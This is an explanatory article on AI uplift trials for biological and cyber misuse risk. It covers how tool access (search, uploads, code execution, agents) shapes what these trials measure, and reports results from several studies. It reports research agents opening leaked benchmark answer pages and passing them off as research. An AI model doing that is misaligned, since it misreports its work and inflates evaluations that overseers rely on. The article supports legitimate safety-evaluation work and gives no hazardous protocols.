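# Tool access for participants in AI uplift trials: web search, documents, code execution and agents

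## What an uplift trial compares, and what counts as a tool

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Organisers randomly split volunteers into groups, give one group the AI, set everyone the same tasks and compare how many in each group succeed. In trials about misuse, the tasks stand in for things an attacker would have to do, most often in biology or in breaking into computer networks. The AI is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer in ordinary prose. Products built on such models can also search the web, read files, run programs and work through long jobs unattended, so organisers must decide which of those abilities participants get. That decision changes what the trial measures and can change its result.

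"Uplift" means the change in human performance that access to the AI causes. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the word a misnomer because it implies a gain, and some trials find none. Organisations also use it in conflicting ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies it to any rise in performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to help for people with harmful aims, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human participants. For misuse, the most useful definition comes from Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), whose *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* defines uplift as the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model, beyond what conventional tools allow.

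### Why the comparison is with the internet

The last part of that definition matters most, because a model may give out information about dangerous pathogens that a search engine can also find. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, faced this problem when it planned an early trial. Testers had already drawn such information out of its GPT-4 model, but hardly anyone had checked whether the model was a better source than the web. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) therefore adopted the principle that improvement over existing resources is the right measure of risk.

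Developers run these trials partly because many have published safety frameworks that commit them to testing their systems for dangerous biological capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* lists uplift studies as one of the available tests, along with benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful output from a model). The Forum, an industry body, also funds a laboratory trial, and its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes the purpose as mapping misuse risks and designing safeguards to match. The European Union's AI Act also mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. Of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the people running them, seven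 dealt in some way with worst-case misuse.

Unlike a benchmark, an uplift trial includes a person using the model. A model can score well on expert questions and still be of little use to someone who does not know what to ask or cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### How the basic design works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 novices with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques and gave them eight weeks to attempt a set of laboratory tasks that together stand in for building a virus. The 77 people in the AI arm could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The 76 in the control arm could use the same websites but not the models.

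Hong and colleagues defined what internet access included. Both groups could use search engines, videos, research databases and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and email and messaging were blocked so that nobody could ask a human expert. For the control group, the trial also blocked AI models on devices and on the network, including the AI summaries that search engines now display. Uplift is always measured relative to what the control group had, and other trials set different limits. Some give the control group human experts or other software.

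Random assignment lets the organisers attribute a difference in results to the AI. In the control group of this trial, scores on a nonverbal reasoning test predicted success at one task, growing cells in culture. If participants had chosen their own group and the stronger reasoners had favoured one, that group would have had an advantage unrelated to AI. Random assignment spreads such differences, including unmeasured ones, across both groups. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance and tends to shrink as the groups grow. Another way to get a fair comparison is to have each participant work both with and without AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a trial of biology tasks done entirely on a computer, ten participants alternated between the two conditions, so each served as their own comparison. Another 47 worked in one condition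 only.

The main analysis counts all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. Two people in the AI arm of the laboratory trial left within 48 hours without opening the models, and they still count as AI-arm participants who did not succeed. Use among the rest ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The trial therefore measures the effect of *offering* the AI. The same applies to each tool, so a search function that nobody uses adds nothing to the group's success rate, however good it is.

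The usual summary is the risk ratio, the success rate in the AI arm divided by the success rate in the control arm. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In the laboratory trial, 4 of 77 people in the AI arm completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), against 5 of 76 in the control arm (6.6%), which gives a ratio of 0.79. That estimate rests on only nine successes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it, so this figure is almost no help in judging whether AI raised or lowered success.

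Vaccaro and colleagues propose the same ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, which they would treat as a warning that the AI has made a new capability possible. That seems right in principle, but a small trial can easily mislead, because zero successes among 76 people is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 4%. Published ratios also differ in kind. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, comes with an interval for an odds ratio, which divides successes by failures in each group before comparing the groups. When AI helps, an odds ratio is always larger than the risk ratio for the same data, so 4.16 and 0.79 cannot be compared directly.

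### How a model uses a tool

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a web page or run a program itself. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, says the model "never runs anything on its own". Other software does these things when the model's output calls for them.

OpenAI's *Function calling* uses the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The application sends the model the question and a description of a weather tool, which states the tool's name, what it does and that it needs a location. The model first outputs a short structured request that names the tool and gives "Paris" as the location. Ordinary software reads the request and looks up the temperature, which is 25 degrees. It then sends the model the question, the tool description, the request and the result. The model now has the temperature in its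 input and writes the sentence that the user sees.

The software carries out any further request in the model's output, repeating the cycle until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit. Anthropic runs this cycle on its own servers for web search and code execution, and a single user message can trigger several searches before a reply appears.

Because the tools sit outside the model, experimenters can give two groups the same model and give tools to only one. Anthropic publishes standard formats for some tools, such as a command line and a browser, and its models call these more reliably than home-made equivalents because their training included thousands of successful uses of those exact formats. A research team that builds its own interface, with its own version of such a tool, may therefore test something weaker than the commercial product that uses the same model.

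### From chat to agent

A trial's *configuration* is the exact system participants receive: the model versions, the tools, the interface, the limits on use and the safeguards. Five kinds of configuration come up repeatedly.

In a chat-only configuration, the model answers from its training and the conversation. It can't look anything up, so it has no information about events after its training ended unless the participant provides it.

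Model search lets the model use the web. The model writes queries, and software fetches pages or passages and adds them to the model's input, a step known as retrieval. Some products extend this into long research runs that end in a written report. Zhang and colleagues gave their AI arm several ordinary chat models and one of these research products, Gemini Deep Research, which was limited to one request an hour.

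Document and image upload is a borderline case. The participant supplies a paper, a manual or a photograph of a result, and its contents go into the model's input. A short file requires no tool call, but a long one may require software to retrieve the relevant passages from a document store. Upload changes what the model has to work from, so any description of a configuration should include it, whether or not it counts as a tool.

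With code execution, the model writes a program, and a computer runs it and returns the output. The output includes any error messages, which the model can use to correct its mistakes. The gain should be largest where an answer depends on exact calculation or on handling long strings of data, because the model can compute a result it would otherwise have to guess.

An agent takes many steps towards a goal with tools, without a human prompt at each one. It repeats the same cycle of request and result for longer, usually with more tools. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in penetration testing, the authorised probing of a computer network for weaknesses. They sorted 40 people into 20 pairs of similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair a coding agent, Claude Code running on the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model. The other worked without any language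 model. Everyone had eight hours. They also ran the agent by itself on the same network. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding this AI-alone condition to the usual two because it helps show whether the person contributes anything.

Real products combine these features, and the combination may matter more than any single feature. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents combined with specialised biology software may have capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators test each separately.

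### A model without tools and a person without the internet

"Chat-only" can mean either that the model has no tools or that the participant has nothing except the model. Readers easily confuse the two. In most trials only the first is true, because participants in the AI arm can also use the internet.

In OpenAI's 2024 trial, participants could search the web but the model could not. The 100 participants, half of them biology experts and half students, worked with either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4. OpenAI switched off the model's browsing and data-analysis tools for security reasons, and acknowledged that these tools could have made the model noticeably more useful. Participants in the AI arm could still find a paper, paste a paragraph from it into the chat and ask what it meant.

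That person is doing by hand what a search tool does in software, and the same text may reach the model either way. The two methods differ in who words the query, how many pages get read, how long it takes, and whether a novice recognises the right page. In such a trial, giving the model search mostly saves participants labour and judgement, and adds little information they couldn't already reach. Doing the work by hand probably becomes a worse substitute further along the list of configurations. Participants need a suitable computer and some know-how to run a model's program themselves, and copying commands and results back and forth for hundreds of steps would use up most of a session.

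Organisers can also do the reverse, blocking a participant's browser but leaving the model's search on, in which case the participant can still reach the web through the model. A description of a trial therefore has to state both what the model could do and what the participant could do without it.

### Two questions about the same trial

In an invented example, 20% of people succeed at a task with the internet only, 35% with the internet and a chat model, and 45% with the internet and the same chat model with tools. The measured uplift depends on which of these configurations a trial compares.

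| Comparison | Difference | Risk ratio | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with tools (45%) against internet only (20%) | 25 points | 2.25 | What the whole AI product adds to the internet |
| Chat with tools (45%) against chat (35%) | 10 points | 1.29 | What tools add to a chat model |
| Chat (35%) against internet only (20%) | 15 points | 1.75 | What a chat model without tools adds to the internet |

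A developer deciding whether a product is safe to release needs to know how much the whole product adds to what people can do with the internet, while one deciding whether to restrict web search or code execution for some users needs to know how much those tools add to chat. A trial with only two arms, chat and internet, measures neither. It would give a ratio of 1.75, and a reader who took that as the uplift from a product with tools would miss 10 of the product's 25 points of uplift.

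Most trials have compared one AI configuration with the internet. Hong and colleagues define their AI arm in a table that lists what was allowed by vendor and model family, with no row for tools. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn what current AI products add. They caution that their estimates may not hold once developers build further tools on top of the models. Zhang and colleagues let participants switch freely between chat models and Deep Research, so their result also reflects the combined effect of models and tools, and it doesn't show how much of the gain came from search.

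Readers can't isolate the effect of tools by subtracting one published trial's result from another's, because the tasks, participants and models also differ. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating any single trial as evidence about one configuration. To learn what tools add, a trial has to randomise people between the same model with and without tools. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar recommendation, listing tool use, retrieval and agent software among the factors that researchers should specify in advance and, where possible, vary. The obstacle is mostly cost, since distinguishing 45% from 35% takes far more participants than distinguishing 45% from 20%.

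## Web search and document upload

A model with a search tool helps a novice who can already search the web mainly by taking over the work of wording the query, picking pages, reading them and turning them into an answer. The model can also make mistakes at each step that a novice would struggle to notice.

### How a model answers from the web

A model with web search enabled searches only if its output calls for a search. In the commercial products tested in *Look It Up* (2025) and *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), the same question may therefore lead to a web query or to an answer from memory. *Confident Fools* told each model to search only for current information or for obscure facts it did not know, and cautioned that other instructions might give different results. A model can easily misapply this instruction by treating a half-remembered fact as known. The novice then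 gets an unchecked answer from a product that advertises web search, and may assume that the model looked it up. In a trial, "search enabled" means only that the model could search, and logs are needed to find out how many answers involved a search.

*Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the later steps in detail for a system used by pairs of students working in a shared chat. The model first rewrites the user's question so that it makes sense on its own, replacing phrases like "it" or "that method" with what they refer to in the conversation. If the question is still ambiguous, the model asks the user to clarify.

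Having the model rewrite queries probably saves novices a lot of effort, because search engines work best with a field's own vocabulary, which novices don't know. An early randomised experiment, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), found that people researching products with a model-based tool finished faster than those using an ordinary search engine, with fewer but more complex queries. But the model may turn a badly framed question into a fluent query about the wrong thing. Among the 80 students in the study by Gong and colleagues, 11 complained of irrelevant or misunderstood answers, and 13 found the clarifying questions a burden.

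Next, software sends the query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of links with short extracts. The system then opens some of the pages. Research agents repeat this many times, using what they find on one page to write the next query. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent studied most closely took between 6 and 16 turns per question on average, depending on the question set. Gong's pairs clicked fewer results when the model searched and summarised for them (13 per task) than when a plugin gave them only a list of links (23 per task).

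Poor sources also get in when the tool chooses pages. Eight of Gong's students reported questionable sources, and seven reported links only weakly related to the question. An expert would reject many such pages at a glance, but a novice searching unaided would often open them, so the tool's choices may be little worse than a novice's own.

The software then fetches the text of each page, and the model extracts the passages relevant to the query. Many novices have more trouble understanding pages than finding them. One internet-only participant in the trial by Zhang and colleagues wrote that the available resources "were far too complex for me to understand" and that a model could have simplified the terms. A chat-only model can also simplify the terms once the participant has pasted in the page. Extraction can drop the conditions attached to a passage, so that the model presents a finding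 from one narrow setting as general advice.

More text can also make an answer worse. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) tested models without human users and found that search access did not improve the quality of the experiments they designed. For one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the share of designs with serious errors rose from 7.67% to 14% when it could search. The paper suggests that unfiltered outside material may disrupt the model's reasoning.

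Finally, the model combines the passages into one answer, with links to the sources for its claims. The novice then doesn't have to take notes or reconcile pages that disagree. Of Gong's 80 students, 52 valued a summary alongside links they could inspect.

The links only help people who open them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a small study of ChatGPT users, participants submitted a correct answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. Participants checked sources in 30 cases overall, and in four of those they still agreed with a wrong answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people seek outside confirmation less often when they use AI. Checking sources is especially hard for novices, because judging whether a technical paper supports a claim takes some of the knowledge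 they lack.

### Uploaded papers and document stores

Document upload helps participants almost entirely with reading, since they have already found the paper. Software converts the file to text, and sometimes also to images, and adds it to the model's input. The participant can then ask the model questions about the paper and repeatedly request plainer explanations. Conversion can scramble tables or drop figures, and the model may misread what is left. A novice may also upload the wrong paper, and a model that has only that paper to work from can explain it clearly without revealing the mistake.

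When a file is too long for the model's input, or when the organisers have assembled a collection of documents in advance (a preloaded document store), software splits the documents into passages and indexes them. For each question, it ranks the passages and gives the model only the top few. Lexical ranking looks for words that a passage shares with the question. Dense ranking converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so it can match a question to a passage that uses different words. This suits novices who don't know the right terms.

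Ranking can work very well on a tidy collection. *Accelerating experimental spintronics research through context provisioning for LLM agents* (2026) reports a test on a physics group's 749-page internal wiki. Dense ranking put the right page in the top ten for 98 of 100 questions, and lexical ranking did so for 92.

A tool can find the right page and still give a wrong answer. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defence lawyers put 100 queries to NotebookLM, which answers from documents its users supply. Although it had a small set of relevant briefs to draw on, 66% of its answers had problems. Some contained invented or wrongly attributed citations, some missed the legal context, and others were incomplete, wordy or irrelevant. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) cites a lower figure for specialised legal research tools, about one wrong answer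 in six queries. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the lawyers counted wordiness as a fault. Both are high enough that a novice who trusts every answer from a document store will pick up errors. Those errors may come from how the tool ranks documents, how it writes the answer, or both.

Preloaded documents can bias an uplift trial in a way that live search does not. If experts choose the documents, the AI arm benefits from their judgement as well as from the model, while the control group has to find its own reading. Any difference between the arms is then partly due to the experts' selection. A real attacker might not have such a selection, in which case the trial would overstate how much the AI product helps them.

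### Meta's 2024 trial

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an early trial in which Meta supplied all of these tools at once with its Llama 3 models. Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. The members of some teams had no formal training, and those of others had some training and practical experience. Control teams had only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3 models with web search, PDF reading, retrieval from a document store, and code execution through Python and the calculation service Wolfram Alpha. Meta filled the store with hundreds of scientific papers found by keyword search, so the collection was broad and probably not selected by an expert.

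Specialists scored each plan at four stages for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either model size, or for the chemical or biological scenarios analysed separately. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of adding to the threat from chemical and biological weapons.

The result is some evidence that tools do not automatically produce uplift, since the AI arm had more tools than those in many later trials. The strength of that evidence is hard to judge. Meta mentions an analysis to make sure the sample was large enough but doesn't report the number of teams, an effect size or a confidence interval, so a reader can't tell whether the result was close to zero or a moderate gain that the trial was too small to confirm. The trial also had no group using Llama 3 without tools, so the tools may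 have added nothing, or they may have helped a model that was otherwise too weak to matter. The models are now more than two years old, so the trial is mainly of historical interest.

Later results on attack planning are mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of an unreleased Amazon model, with 527 non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Like Meta's trial, it compared access to a model with access to an ordinary search engine, so the contribution of any single tool is unknown. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch with the model and for existing plans revised with it. Only the radiological scenario met that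 standard, and it no longer did after Amazon added safeguards.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio trial

In a trial by Zhang and colleagues, participants worked on computer-based biology tasks from eight benchmarks. The data company Scale AI ran the trial with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities. Ten people without a science background, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered six sets of written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and some Python experience did the coding tasks, usually one each. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a typical multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task. Every half hour, participants recorded their best guess and how confident they were in it.

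Participants in the AI arm could use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models, plus the web research product Gemini Deep Research.

Access to this collection raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI arm did better on seven of the eight benchmarks, in some cases by a wide margin.

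| Task set | Longest time allowed | Mean score, internet only | Mean score, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| One coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 5 hours | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 0.582 | 0.534 |

Novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the experts scored 0.222. Part of the novices' lead may come from extra time, since they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had only 15 to 30.

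The trial also complicates the worry about false confidence. People in both arms were badly overconfident, but those with AI were somewhat less so. When participants said they were 100% sure, average accuracy was about 0.45 with AI and 0.35 without. Models sometimes give wrong answers in confident language, but novices who rely on web pages instead often misread them and feel confident too. About 83% of participants in the AI arm tried to verify the models' answers.

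### Why that trial cannot isolate search

Deep Research was the only product in the AI arm that the researchers describe as having internet access, and one participant with AI listed the models' lack of current internet access as a weakness. People used Deep Research on 37.5% of the tasks, but comparing those tasks with the rest would not reliably measure the value of search, because participants chose when to use it. If they saved it for the hardest questions, it could look useless even if it helped, and if the most diligent people used it most, it would look better than it is. Random assignment prevents this kind of bias in comparisons between the AI arm and the controls, but not in comparisons between things that people in the AI arm chose to do.

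Even a fair comparison of that kind would measure more than search, because Deep Research also spends longer on a question than a chat model does and writes up its findings as a report. Participants could make only one request an hour, which limited them to one or two in a 90-minute task. The list of models also changed when Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, although only 11% of participants used it and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

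A rough calculation suggests that search was not the main cause of the gain. Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points across all tasks. For Deep Research to account for all of that, accuracy on the tasks where people used it would have had to rise by about 32 points, from 5% to 37%, with the chat models adding nothing on the other tasks. That seems unlikely, because models given the questions directly often did better than the novices who used those models. Most of the uplift probably came from what the models had learned in training and could explain, though the trial can't show how much search added.

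### A paper that only the participants received

The Long-Form Virology benchmark is the closest the trial came to testing document access, though unintentionally. The researchers gave human participants in both arms the published paper that documents the method behind the task, but did not give it to the models, which had to find suitable literature. This was the only benchmark where AI did not help: the two arms scored about the same, with the controls slightly ahead.

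Zhang and colleagues think that giving participants the paper meant they had to read literature rather than find it, which removed much of what a model would normally add. This fits the idea that much of the work AI saves novices is finding sources. The models may also have drawn on other sources and given advice that conflicted with the paper. The researchers left a required section out of the instructions for human participants as well, but both arms had the same instructions, so this doesn't readily explain why the arms didn't differ.

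Neither explanation has much evidence behind it yet. About 15 people attempted this one task, and no group worked without the paper. A proper test would give the paper to half of the participants in each arm and, for half of the AI-arm participants who received it, to the model as well. Until someone runs that test, the safest lesson is that a trial that hands out a key source should report who received it and whether the model did too.

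### When the answers are online

Search creates another problem for trials that reuse public test questions. A few of Zhang's participants found questions posted in full online from two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and LAB-Bench (practical biology research). The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and gathered more on other benchmarks. They kept LAB-Bench, where participants could find only a few questions, and asked participants not to look at the answers.

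That request can work for a person who recognises the page, but not in the same way for a model, which may open the page, take the answer and present it as the result of research. Wang and colleagues examined how often research agents working alone do this on medical and biological questions. The agent they studied most closely came across both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of the items in MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions. When it had found an answer, it was right more than 95% of the time on MedMCQA and two other sets, and about 73% of the time on MedXpertQA, a much harder set on which it scored 41% overall. Gemini Deep Research, the product used in Zhang's trial, opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from another medical exam set.

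The effect was smaller on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent found explicit answers to only 3 of 149 biology, chemistry and medical questions, and Wang and colleagues estimated that leakage inflated its score by up to 4%. This estimate assumes that questions with and without signs of leakage were equally difficult. If it is roughly right, leaked answers can't explain a threefold rise in accuracy, particularly as Humanity's Last Exam supplied only 18 of the questions in Zhang's trial and several of the other benchmarks were private.

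In a human trial, leaked answers shrink measured uplift if the control group finds them and inflate it if the model does. The second case is probably more common where models can search, because an agent opens more pages than a person does and the participant may never see which ones. Zhang and colleagues' platform automatically logged all queries except those to Deep Research, for which they relied on participants to upload the reports. Deep Research was therefore the hardest tool to check, though it was also the most likely to find a leaked answer. Wang and colleagues recommend private or newly written questions, test environments that block known answer pages, and records of every query and page visited. Private questions seem the most dependable of these for a human trial, because organisers can block pages only if they know where the answers are.

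### Experiments that vary search for human users

The best direct comparison of the same kind of assistant with and without search comes from outside biosecurity. In Gong's study, 40 pairs of students each completed four research tasks, on AI painting, childhood autism, Romantic music and air pollution, using a different tool for each. The tools were Google, a plugin that returned search results inside the chat, a model without web search, and a model that searched the web and cited its sources. The order and the matching of tools to topics rotated across pairs. Each pair worked together for up to 20 minutes, then each student wrote a report alone. A language model graded the reports from 1 to 7 for richness (whether the report contained enough relevant, specific information) and synthesis (whether it connected the facts into an explanation).

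| Tool | Minutes until the pair stopped messaging | Report richness | Report synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 16.1 | 4.56 | 4.64 |
| Search plugin, results only | 17.5 | 4.48 | 4.62 |
| Model without search | 19.3 | 4.21 | 4.48 |
| Model with search | 20.5 | 4.24 | 4.44 |

Adding search to the model made almost no difference to the students' reports, although students rated the information from the version with search as significantly more complete and were more satisfied with it. Both versions felt like less work than Google, but neither saved time or led to richer reports. Gong and colleagues attribute this partly to a limit on the length of the models' replies.

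This result is a reason not to judge a search tool by how useful participants say it is. It is weaker evidence that search adds nothing in an uplift trial, because any current model knows the topics well, students using the models could not also search for themselves, and the grading did not measure whether the reports were correct, which is where sources should help most.

A randomised trial with 127 law students compared a retrieval tool with a reasoning model. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with Vincent AI, which draws on a legal database, and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI model designed to reason before it answers (Michigan Law, 2025). The resulting article, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, reports that both tools improved the quality of the work. The news aggregator Best of AI gives the productivity gains as 38% to 115% for Vincent and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. According to *Ready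 for Primetime* (2025), published by Vincent's maker, vLex, Vincent produced far fewer made-up facts than o1-preview and fewer even than students working without AI. That would be an important benefit of retrieval, but the claim comes from the vendor, and the two products differ in more than retrieval.

Chat and search together do not reliably beat search alone, either. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), people with both a chat model and a web search engine answered 61.4% of health questions correctly. In an earlier study, people using a standard search engine scored 65% on the same tasks. The two studies had different participants, so the 3.6-point gap may not reflect a real difference, but the results show no sign that adding chat helped.

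Search probably matters more when the model does not already know the answer. Wang and colleagues ran the same research agent, with no human user, with web search on and off. On MedQA, a medical exam set where the agent already scored 89% without search, search added about 2 points. On the harder MedXpertQA, where very few of the answers had leaked, search raised accuracy from 28% to 41%. Uplift trials that use obscure, difficult questions are closer to MedXpertQA. Only a trial with people could measure how much of this gain would reach a participant who can also search and paste pages into a chat.

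## Code execution and data files in a laboratory trial

The model has to analyze a participant's data to answer questions about it, such as whether the DNA they have just assembled matches the intended design, because web search can't find the answers. Code execution makes this analysis much more reliable when it involves long strings of letters or exact arithmetic.

### Why models make mistakes with long strings

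Software splits text into chunks called tokens before a language model receives it. In ordinary English the tokens are often whole words, but the software cuts a meaningless string of letters into irregular pieces. One extra letter can change where the next cuts fall, so two strings that differ by a single letter may reach the model as rather different series of tokens.

A model comparing two strings can't track its place in each as exactly as a person can by moving a finger along both printed copies. It matches stretches by their content and approximate location, which is difficult when the same short patterns recur hundreds of times. Its answer may skip a stretch or contain a plausible but wrong letter, and the wording gives no sign of the error.

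Even a small error rate per letter makes a mistake likely in a long string. If a model handled each letter correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would have less than a 1% chance of handling 5,000 letters without a mistake.

Models have similar trouble with arithmetic. When a model writes the product of two long numbers directly, it starts with the leading digits, which depend on carries from digits it has yet to write. Models do much better when they write out intermediate steps. Current ones rarely fail on short calculations, but a long calculation still gives them many chances to miscopy a number.

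### Finding one missing letter

These two strings are made up, and the second lacks one letter of the first:

```
RSTRRSTSRTSRTTRSRTSR
RSTRRSTRTSRTTRSRTSR
```

Suppose a participant saves two strings in separate files, uploads them and asks where they differ. If code execution is on, the model can write a short program that opens the files and compares them.

The simplest such program compares the two strings position by position. It would list eleven mismatches and one letter left over at the end of the first string. Every comparison is correct, but the output is misleading because removing one letter shifts everything after it. The strings' lengths, 20 and 19 letters, are a clue, as is the fact that the mismatches begin only at position 8. The model can then write a second program that allows gaps, a method known as alignment. That program finds a single difference, an S missing from the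 second string at position 8. The same method works on strings of 5,000 letters, which are impractical to check by eye.

The uploaded file matters almost as much as the program. If the participant pastes the strings into the chat, the model may have to copy them into the program it writes, and a single copying error will make the program compare the wrong strings even if its code is correct. When the program reads the strings directly from the file, the model doesn't have to copy them.

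Errors are still possible with code execution. The participant can upload the wrong file or ask the wrong question. The model can choose an unsuitable method (as in the first attempt above), misjudge which differences matter, or answer without running any code.

### What participants did in the Active Site trial

Novices faced several problems of this kind in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied biological subjects.

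Participants had five tasks. The warm-up was to measure very small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing in culture, to join supplied pieces of DNA into two specified rings (molecular cloning), and to produce a harmless virus. The fifth was to measure how much RNA a sample contained. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who graded the samples did not know which arm each came from.

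Code execution could have helped with some of these tasks much more than others. In cloning, participants had to work out which of the supplied DNA pieces fitted together and later compare their finished sequence with the target, which meant comparing two long strings. The RNA task ended in a calculation from instrument data. Cell culture depended more on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells were healthy, so a photograph was more likely to be useful than a program.

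Before being randomly assigned to groups, all participants took a four-hour course on using AI, with exercises on images, documents and hallucinations. Participants in the AI arm could use models from Anthropic's Claude 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and several OpenAI families, including o3, and they got newer models from the same companies as these came out. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests, so the classifiers can't explain a lack of uplift.

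### Results

AI access did not raise the share of people who completed all three core tasks, and no single task showed a statistically significant difference.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
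| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Cell culture came closest to a clear effect, with a P value of 0.059 in a one-sided test for benefit. Participants in the AI arm also succeeded at it about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. That comparison is less trustworthy because excluding people by attendance can undo the balance that random assignment created.

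The trial was too small because fewer participants succeeded than planned. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. At the lower rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. For a typical task of this sort, they estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, there is about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it suggests modest uplift but doesn't confirm it. It does make a very large effect unlikely.

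Partial progress also favored the AI arm. The paper divides four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI arm completed each step except the last one in cloning. (Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17 steps.) This evidence is weaker than it looks because the steps are not independent. If a few more people in the AI arm start a task and keep going, that arm will also be ahead at each later step.

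The overall result surprised most of those who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, before the result was known, what percentage of participants would finish the core tasks. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

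### How people used the models

Participants in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day and ran fewer web searches than the control group. They spent more time with the models than on any single website, but both arms most often named YouTube as a helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, and those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

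Participants could get workable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models, but for cloning the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but did not submit a correct request any sooner. This would be expected if the models helped participants work out where to start faster but did not improve their answers.

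The paper reports how many participants used only one tool, image upload. About 60% of the AI arm uploaded at least one image. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the count covers ChatGPT and Gemini but not Claude, whose logs did not include files.

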